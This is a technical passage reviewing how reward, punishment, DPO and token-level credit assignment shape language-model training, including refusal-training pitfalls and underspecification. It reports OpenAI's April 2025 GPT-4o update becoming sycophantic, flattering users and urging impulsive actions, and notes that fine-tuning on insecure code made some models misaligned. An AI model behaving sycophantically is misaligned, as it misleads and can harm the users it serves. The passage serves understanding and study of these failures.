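The experiment trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training used only the wrong solutions and punished them, while another used only the correct solutions and rewarded them. For comparison, other models learned from both kinds, some of them using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that, like the Olmo 3 recipe, is based on group averages.

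The results are reported as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also depends on variety, because a model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from more attempts. The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on the 2025 AIME, a much harder school competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 16 | AIME, 256 |
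|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |

On MATH, punishing wrong answers improved single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did, and the model could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as before. Rewarding correct answers helped it solve more problems in one attempt but fewer in sixteen or more. The AIME figures are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

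The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Punishing wrong answers raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it reaches with that mode turned on. Rewarding correct answers didn't improve its accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how reward and punishment change the probabilities of individual tokens. Rewarding a correct solution makes the one the model wrote more likely and everything else less likely, including other correct solutions. Punishing a wrong solution makes it less likely and raises the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities. If the model is already good at mathematics, many of these alternatives will be correct. Punishment also stops here once the model no longer makes the mistake.

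Chance in the draws seems to matter for this explanation. Suppose that "I" is the only right opening in the four-token example, and that training averages the pushes over everything the model might draw. Rewarding the right draws then gives an average push of +0.16 on "I" and −0.14 on "Sure", and punishing the wrong draws gives the same numbers. The two methods would therefore be identical for a single small step with unlimited draws. Real training uses eight draws per problem and makes several updates with them, which probably lets a difference build up, because correct solutions that weren't drawn lose probability when training rewards right draws and gain it when training punishes wrong ones.

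### Likely and unlikely mistakes

Zhu and colleagues report that punishment preserves variety, while Ren and Sutherland report that it concentrates probability on one answer (the squeezing effect). These results appear to conflict, but the main difference between the studies is in what gets punished.

Zhu and colleagues' training is on-policy, which means that the model has just written the answers itself. It usually writes tokens that it considers likely, so these attract most of the punishment. As with rewards, the average push is the full push times the chance of a draw, which is now

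$$-p_y(1 - p_y)$$

or −0.21 for "Sure" and −0.02 for "No". A fixed dataset of curt refusals would instead punish "No" with −0.98 every time.

Zhu and colleagues include this factor of $p_y$ in the loss they analyse. The loss they trained with divides by the token's probability when the model sampled it. This cancels the factor at first, but the factor still applies on average because the model rarely samples unlikely tokens. The product is also tiny for tokens with probabilities near 1, so full stops and common words get less punishment than in unlikelihood training.

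Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the explanation more directly. They trained models on both correct and wrong answers, but multiplied the strength of the push on selected tokens by 5 or by 0.2. They tracked entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy rose when they more strongly punished the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong answers, and fell when they did the same to the least likely fifth, so both findings hold, but for different tokens. They used this result to build a training method that gives extra weight early on to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in correct ones. The method gradually reduces the extra weight, because keeping it for too long made performance collapse.

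On-policy punishment still fails if the model has no good alternatives. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared mathematics, which Qwen2.5-7B already handled fairly well, with logic puzzles that it almost never solved. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Logic puzzles (SynLogic) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 |
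| Correct answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 |

Punishing wrong answers worked nearly as well as the full method in mathematics, but it taught the model nothing about the puzzles. A Llama model also learned nothing about the puzzles from its wrong answers, though it reached 13.0% by learning from its few correct ones. The models trained on wrong answers kept more variety in their answers, but on the puzzles the additional answers were also wrong.

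The same probably applies to refusals, although none of these experiments trained on them. If a model complies with a harmful request 70% of the time and declines 20% of the time, punishing the compliant answers should produce more refusals. If it declines once in 10,000 times, punishment will mostly produce other ways of complying, and the developers will need demonstrations of refusals.

Even in mathematics, the result depends on the model. Tang and colleagues trained three models on wrong answers only. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, though less than when it learned from both right and wrong answers. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues think the garbling arose because training kept moving probability away from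 likely tokens, until irrelevant ones had a real chance of coming up. This is the reverse of squeezing, because the model spreads its probability too widely.

Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. Adding back the correct answers at a tenth of their normal weight prevented this. The mixture scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256, so it kept nearly all of the variety. Tang and colleagues got their best results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they gave correct answers half the weight of wrong ones. A small reward for correct answers seems to be enough to keep the probability taken from wrong answers from scattering.

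### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

On-policy training reduces squeezing but doesn't eliminate it. A thousand-token solution will usually contain several tokens that the model gave a probability of 2% or less. If the solution is wrong, training pushes each of them down at nearly full strength.

Zhu and colleagues and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) start from the same expression, in which punishing a token $y$ raises the logit of another token $k$ by an amount proportional to $p_y p_k$. Zhu and colleagues see this as a strength, because probability goes to alternatives that were already likely under the model. *Anchored Policy Optimization* calls it a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, objects that less likely but valid ways of solving a problem get almost none of that probability, and warns of an irreversible loss of variety.

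In the four-token example, punishing "Sure" makes every other token more likely, but "I" goes from 2.5 times as likely as "It" to 2.8 times. A punishment can therefore make the model less certain overall while widening the gap between its second and third choices.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, looked for squeezing in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on sets of 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 problems and measured every hundred steps how many AIME problems it could solve within 128 attempts. The number didn't rise steadily in any of the three runs, although reinforcement learning usually improves accuracy on a single attempt. Huo and colleagues attribute this to squeezing and give a mathematical argument for it. The experiment alone can't establish that squeezing was the cause, because GRPO also rewards correct answers, and reward reduced variety most in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

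Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with training the model on its own earlier answers as if they were demonstrations. They choose mainly answers that the model considered unlikely, including wrong ones, to restore probability that squeezing has removed. This resembles the SFT on both answers that Ren and Sutherland tried before preference training, but it is repeated and uses the model's own answers. On one competition test, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained this way solved 63.3% of the problems within 128 attempts, ten percentage points more than with ordinary GRPO.

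Ren also extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO. A wrong solution often shares many steps with a correct one, so punishing all its tokens can also hold back the correct solution. Ren and co-workers estimate which tokens in a wrong answer have this effect and punish those tokens less, which improved average maths scores for several Qwen2.5 models. Pei and colleagues' gate serves a similar purpose, but it identifies tokens that a bad instruction makes more likely.

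### Which wrong answers teach most

Developers can also choose more useful mistakes to punish. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, point out that most methods treat a formatting error and a subtle flaw in reasoning as equally bad, since both lead to a wrong final answer. They suspected that a model would learn more from the subtle flaws.

To get enough wrong solutions that look right, they used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model to write them. The training rewarded wrong final answers presented with clear formatting and coherent reasoning. A separate reward model scored how convincing each solution was. In one example, it gave the plausible wrong solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13.

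Di and colleagues then used the plausible solutions as the worse answers in preference pairs, with the target model's own correct solutions as the better ones. They tested this on two Qwen models and a Llama model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over seven tests rose by about two points. Training with the plausible solutions improved on reinforcement learning consistently across the three models, but training with ordinary wrong answers or two other kinds didn't. They also cite earlier work in which a model learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

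Di and colleagues suggest that a plausible mistake forces the model to learn a finer distinction. The squeezing effect could also explain the result. A plausible solution probably contains more tokens to which the target model assigns high probability, so punishing it should squeeze less than punishing an obviously bad one. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The plausible solutions also came from a different model, so the target models may still have assigned some of them low probability, especially the Llama model, which belongs to another family.

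## Ranked pairs and single scores for whole answers

Developers usually compare an answer with others before training a model against it. They either pair it with a better answer, as in DPO, or score it alongside others and train against it if it falls below their average. Both methods rely on judgements of whole answers, but training adjusts the probabilities of single tokens, so it also raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens that had nothing to do with the judgement.

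### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to train on preference pairs without the separate reward model that InstructGPT had needed. They started from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the scores of the model's answers while penalising it for moving away from a frozen reference model (normally the model after SFT). For the model $\pi$ that best meets this aim, the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

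$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, puts the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The subtraction removes $c(x)$. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this chance:

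$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_l - \Delta_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The square bracket contains an SFT push on the better answer and a reversed SFT push on the worse one. The factor $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_l - \Delta_w))$ is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it starts at 0.5, rises to 0.88 if $\Delta_l$ exceeds $\Delta_w$ by 20, and falls to 0.12 if $\Delta_w$ exceeds $\Delta_l$ by 20. Training therefore pushes less on pairs that the model already separates well, unlike plain reversed SFT. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could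 degenerate without this factor.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, so it can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely. If training lowers the log-probability of the better answer from −20 to −25 and that of the worse answer from −22 to −47, the gap grows by 20 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The better answer has nonetheless become about 150 times less likely.

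### Where the two pushes cancel

At the first token, both answers follow the same prompt, so both pushes act on the same set of logits. For a token that opens neither answer, the reward's $-p_k$ and the punishment's $+p_k$ cancel exactly. Leaving out the common factor in front of the bracket, the sum is

$$\text{push on } z_k = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for the better token} \\ -1 & \text{for the worse token} \\ 0 & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

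In the four-token example, punishing the curt refusal "No" by itself mostly raised "Sure". If developers instead mark a polite refusal that starts with "I" as better than the curt one, the reward for "I" cancels the part of the punishment that would have raised "Sure". A unit step then raises the probability of "I" from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers that of "Sure" from 0.70 to 0.53, so the total chance of a refusal rises from 0.22 to 0.41.

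The cancellation lasts only while the two answers share the same text. In Ren's example, one answer begins "I think" and the other begins "I don't believe". The pushes on "I" cancel. At the second token, "think" gains and "don't" loses, and the pushes on all other tokens cancel. From the third token on, the reward acts on what follows "I think" and the punishment on what follows "I don't", which are different inputs with different logits. The two pushes can still offset each other through shared weights, but less and less as the texts diverge. The squeezing effect, in which punishing an unlikely token moves probability to the most likely one, therefore returns for most of a long answer.

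Ren checked this with a tiny model that had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicted each token from the one before it. The rewarded and punished sequences were random. Training on the rewarded sequences alone flattened the model's probabilities. Adding punished sequences of the same length, pushed down as strongly as the rewarded ones were pushed up, concentrated the probabilities on a few tokens. This would not have happened if the pushes had cancelled at every position.

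### Three ways to widen a gap

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when both answers move in the same direction. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes them by

$$\delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2)$$

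where $C$ is a positive number. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the weight changes that raise one answer also raise the other. Suppose it is 5, while $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is 4 and $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ is 9. With $C$ at 1, the better answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the worse answer's by 4. If the 4 and the 9 change places, the better answer rises by 4 and the worse one by 1. The gap grows by 3 either way. Only when the product is smaller than both squares does the better answer rise while the worse one falls.

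In models trained to summarise Reddit posts, Yuan and colleagues observed cases where the better and worse answers both became more likely, and cases where both became less likely. The worse answer often had the larger gradient, so it was common for both to become less likely. A rise in both matters most in safety training, because the harmful answer can become more likely even as the model learns to rank it below the safe one.

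### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. Earlier studies had attributed this fall to factors such as long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity, but Razin and colleagues produced it with one prompt and one-word answers.

Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token saying whether it agreed. Three small models went through a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

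| Model | Preferred over | Before | After the fall | Other tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing "Yes". In the first three rows, the two answers had similar meanings, and some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

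The four-token arithmetic can't produce this result because it lets each logit move independently. In a real model, a token's logit is the dot product of a vector that the last layer stores for that token and a hidden vector that the network computes from the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along the difference between their token vectors, which leaves out whatever the two tokens have in common.

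Suppose each token's vector has two entries, the first for agreement and the second for plainness. "Yes" is (1, 1), "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). The dot product of this difference with each token's vector is the change in that token's logit after a unit step.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
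| "No" | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| "Never" | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | +2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

"No" is now about 60 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen. But "Yes" has gained the most, because it differs from "Never" in both respects. Training also changes the token vectors, which raises "No" directly, so the preferred token falls only when the effect through the hidden vector is stronger.

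### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, which counted as better than other answers. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model ranked them.

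DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because refusal was the only training goal. Off-policy data can't explain it either, because the models had written both answers themselves.

The likely cause is that more than 70% of the prompts were paired with two refusals. Training on these pairs raised one refusal relative to the other, much as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved to answers that complied. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two compliant answers. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had with the full set.

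To find such pairs in advance, they derived a similarity measure from their analysis of the gradient, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the other answer. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. Razin and colleagues picked groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score from two public preference datasets and trained on each group separately. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two answers, which an earlier study had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict these drops.

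They then kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length because the score rises when the worse answer is long. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Training on the full set with an SFT term for the preferred answer added to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more made refusals fall again, so most of the labelled data was counterproductive for these two models.

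Displacement is often harmless in other settings. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, presumably because the displaced probability went to other good answers. The risk is greatest when both answers in a pair share the quality the developer cares about. The Olmo 3 pairs, which set a large model's answer against a much smaller model's, probably avoid some of this risk because the answers differ so much.

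### Remedies since 2024

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the loss rather than the data that filtering removes. It proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalizes moving away from the reference model only on the answers in the dataset. Under that objective, the best model gives each answer in a pair at most 37% of its original probability if some answer outside the dataset would score at least as well. Because the data contains only two answers per prompt, this condition nearly always holds.

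Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one. If the better answer becomes half as likely, its $\beta$ doubles, which should counteract a further fall. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over pairs of Reddit summaries. SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards whatever a model could learn from pairs of similar answers. Their method, ComPO, uses those pairs without calculating a gradient from them. It makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update. Pairs whose answers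 clearly differ still go through an ordinary method such as DPO. ComPO improved on existing methods in models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but Chen and colleagues say only that their measurements of individual pairs are consistent with less displacement.

A third approach weakens the punishment when the worse answer is already unlikely, as Gradient-Gated DPO also does. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, note that DPO's factor shrinks too slowly to prevent squeezing by moderately unlikely answers. They multiply the worse answer's term by another factor, which approaches zero as the answer's average log-probability per token falls below a chosen floor. They tested this on a Qwen model with 72 billion weights that takes images as well as text. Their method scored 142.6 on a standard measure of image captions, compared with 136.9 for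 DPO and 136.5 for SFT. On MMBench, a broad test of questions about images, DPO left the original score of 84.9 unchanged, while their method raised it to 89.6.

Captions and summaries are very different from refusals, so for a developer who wants a model to refuse more, there is more direct evidence for filtering, although it comes from two models with at most 8 billion weights.

### A score as a weight on SFT

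A score avoids the need for pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives the basic update for a scored answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model draw an answer $y$, gives it a score $R$, and moves the weights in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, such as the group average in the Olmo 3 recipe. This direction is called a policy gradient. The second factor is the SFT direction for the same answer, so the update is SFT with a weight of $R - b$. An answer that scores 0.3 above the baseline, for instance, gets three tenths of an SFT step. DPO fits the same pattern, with equal and opposite weights for the two answers in a pair.

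If every answer scored 1 and there were no baseline, each step would push up whichever answers the model happened to draw. Averaged over all possible draws, these pushes would cancel, because raising one answer's probability lowers the others'. But a real run uses only a few draws per prompt, so noise remains. Subtracting the baseline removes the part of the score that all answers share, and much of the noise with it.

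The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the single weight $A = R - b$ multiplies every term. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting push as $A(1 - p)$ on the logit of each token the model drew and $-A p_k$ on every alternative. The formula is the same whether that token helped or hurt the score.

### A good answer with one bad sentence

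Suppose a model answers "How do I kill a Python process?" with "Run pkill python. This stops all your Python processes. It also deletes their scripts." The first two sentences are right and the third is false. A judge gives the whole answer a score of 0.4. The table shows the push on three of the answer's tokens when the other answers to the prompt were good (group average 0.6) and when they were poor (group average 0.3).

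| Token | Probability | Push, average 0.6 | Push, average 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pkill" (correct command) | 0.40 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Full stop after the command | 0.99 | −0.002 | +0.001 |
| "deletes" (false claim) | 0.10 | −0.18 | +0.09 |

In the better group, training makes the correct command less likely because of a mistake two sentences later. In the poorer group, training makes both the command and the false claim more likely, but it pushes the false claim up more strongly because the model had given "deletes" a lower probability.

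Sampling more answers can help separate the effect of the command from that of the false claim. The command will also appear in answers that score well, and the false claim mainly in answers that score badly, so over many groups the pushes should add up to make "pkill" more likely and "deletes" less likely. This works only if the two sometimes appear separately. If the model nearly always adds the false claim after the command, the scores contain almost no information about which of the two lowered them.

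Ren gives a real example in which the question asks how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong solution lists all the primes correctly but omits 29 when it picks out the odd ones, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO, the common method based on group averages, gives the correct list the same negative weight as the error. To measure the effect, Ren and co-workers took 40 mathematics questions with eight solutions each and compared one step of GRPO with one step on the correct solutions alone. For most questions, GRPO raised the probability of the correct solutions less than training on them alone did.

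### Assigning credit to single tokens

The credit assignment problem is working out which tokens were responsible for an answer's score. The most direct approach is to measure how the expected score changes over the course of the answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method called VinePPO that stops at a point in the answer, has the model finish it several times, and averages the scores. If completions that start after the second sentence of the Python answer average 0.7, and the actual answer got 0.4, then the third sentence accounts for the loss. VinePPO did better than standard methods on two mathematics tests, but it needs several new completions for every point it checks, which takes a lot of computation for long answers.

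Some methods published in 2026 need less computation because they estimate credit from the model's own probabilities. He and colleagues use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They proved that, on average, a token can carry no more information about the final result than its entropy, so a full stop that the model was certain to write can't have decided the result. They then trained a Qwen mathematics model on only some of the tokens. When they rewarded only the tokens the model was confident about in correct solutions, training took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as when they rewarded only the uncertain ones, and the model solved fewer problems when given 32 attempts at each. In wrong solutions, penalising the uncertain tokens also worked faster than penalising the confident ones.

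One method gives a larger share of the weight to tokens where the model is uncertain, as measured by entropy. With the settings used, no token's weight changes by more than 10%, and the results were competitive with similar methods but not clearly better. Entropy indicates only where the model had a choice, and the model may be just as uncertain between two harmless synonyms as between a true claim and a false one.

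*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. This suits the Python answer, because most of the penalty could go to the third sentence. But the sign still comes from the whole answer, as in the method of He and colleagues. In the poorer group, where the answer scored above average, such a method can reduce the reward for the false sentence but can't make it negative.

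Other methods look for the tokens that a particular judgement depends on. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with training that combines several rewards, such as whether a database query runs and whether it follows instructions. It feeds the finished answer through the model twice, once with and once without the information that one reward depends on, and compares the predictions for each token. In one example, the model had queried a nonexistent table called "telefone" instead of "phone". Tokens where the two predictions differ most get most of that reward's weight. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which change at each position would raise the score, and gives more weight to tokens whose update points in that direction.

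Better credit assignment can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If a judge scores flattery highly, perfect credit assignment will reward exactly the flattering words.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found it sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

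The update's training added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumb rates the whole answer, and a user may press it because the answer was correct, quick or pleasant to read. OpenAI combines several rewards, and their relative weights shape the result. Suppose the main reward gives a plain answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.65, while a reward learned from thumbs gives them 0.60 and 0.80. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, the plain answer scores higher by 0.025. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by the same amount. If both answers contain the same advice, the pushes on the advice largely offset each other, leaving a reward for the praise.

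This matches OpenAI's favoured explanation. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more generally blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

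The tests before release had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on which answers users prefer, so they were likely to share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

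OpenAI established that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic and that a thumbs-based reward was part of its training, but not how much of the change that reward caused. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" in combination. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement includes a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, which would separate the causes. Restoring the old version couldn't separate them because it reversed all the changes at once.

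## Which rule a model takes from its examples

Even if training credited every token correctly, the examples would not determine when the model should apply the behavior they show. Suppose a fine-tuning set pairs 1,000 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. By accident, every harmful request contains a violent word and no harmless one does. Refusing harmful requests and refusing requests with a violent word both fit this set perfectly, but a model that learns the second rule will also refuse harmless requests, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

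Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification, a term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Applied to fine-tuning, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many rules.
2. The training loss doesn't distinguish between rules that fit the examples equally well.
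3. The choice between them therefore depends on what the model already represents and what is easy to change in it.
4. So the rule a model learns may differ from the one its developers intended.

### Many rules with the same loss

Logically, any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Which Features Matter*. Most of these rules are absurd, such as declining harmful requests except on Tuesdays, so the argument matters only if more than one plausible rule fits the examples.

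Warstadt and colleagues built 20 sentence-sorting tasks in which two plausible rules both fit the training labels. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". Sentences labelled 0 had neither feature. The researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on these sentences, then tested them on new sentences with only one of the two features to see whether each model was sorting by grammar or by word order.

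Two rules that give the same probabilities for every training example have the same loss by definition. Exact ties are rare in practice, and developers also influence which rule the model learns by stopping training early or penalising large changes to the weights. But *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that a good fit to the examples can reveal very little about the rule the model learned.

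Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a code, without its coordinates. The models differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines joining cities. In each training question, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups.

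On new questions of the trained kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, which a developer who tested only questions like those in the training set would have missed. The final pretraining losses all lay within 5% of one another and were little help in finding the models that generalised well. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

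### What the pretrained model contributes

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. When they gave the network the true coordinates throughout training, average accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. With scrambled coordinates, it stayed at 17%. They also trained the hidden vectors of two models that generalised badly to match those of a good model, which raised accuracy to 28% and 27%. When they trained the two models to copy the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. These are direct interventions, so they support the third premise better than a correlation would, but the main experiments used tiny models in an artificial world. A similar transfer between versions of Pythia, a family of real language models, also improved generalisation.

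A model can represent the right feature and still rely on a different one. Warstadt and colleagues found that most of their models could learn either feature in a task when only that feature predicted the label. When both predicted it, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface feature, such as word order or capital letters. Only the public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed grammar with some regularity, though it often didn't. Much of the additional pretraining therefore went into learning which features to use. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* describes a similar earlier finding that a feature's influence depends on how easy it is to extract after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data.

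However, more pretraining doesn't steadily improve these preferences. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested Olmo 3 at many points during its pretraining. In one test, the prompt contained arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. The largest Olmo 3 model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

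That test involved examples in a prompt, but fine-tuning gave similar results. Wen and colleagues trained neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on the same insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. They also gave two checkpoints, saved after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the same general fine-tuning with 1,000 safety examples. The earlier one scored 53% and the later one 21% for resisting attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer. They had picked these two because one did especially well and the other especially badly on the simpler tests, so the gap between typical checkpoints is probably smaller. They suspect that the relevant representations break and recover during pretraining, but have not shown this directly.

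The phrase "easy to change" also has some support. In Yang and Park's experiment, the models whose weights changed least in fine-tuning tended to generalise best. The others fitted the training questions by reshaping their internal maps. A model's existing representations therefore strongly affect how it generalises from its training examples, though they don't limit what it can fit.

### Training a model to box its answers

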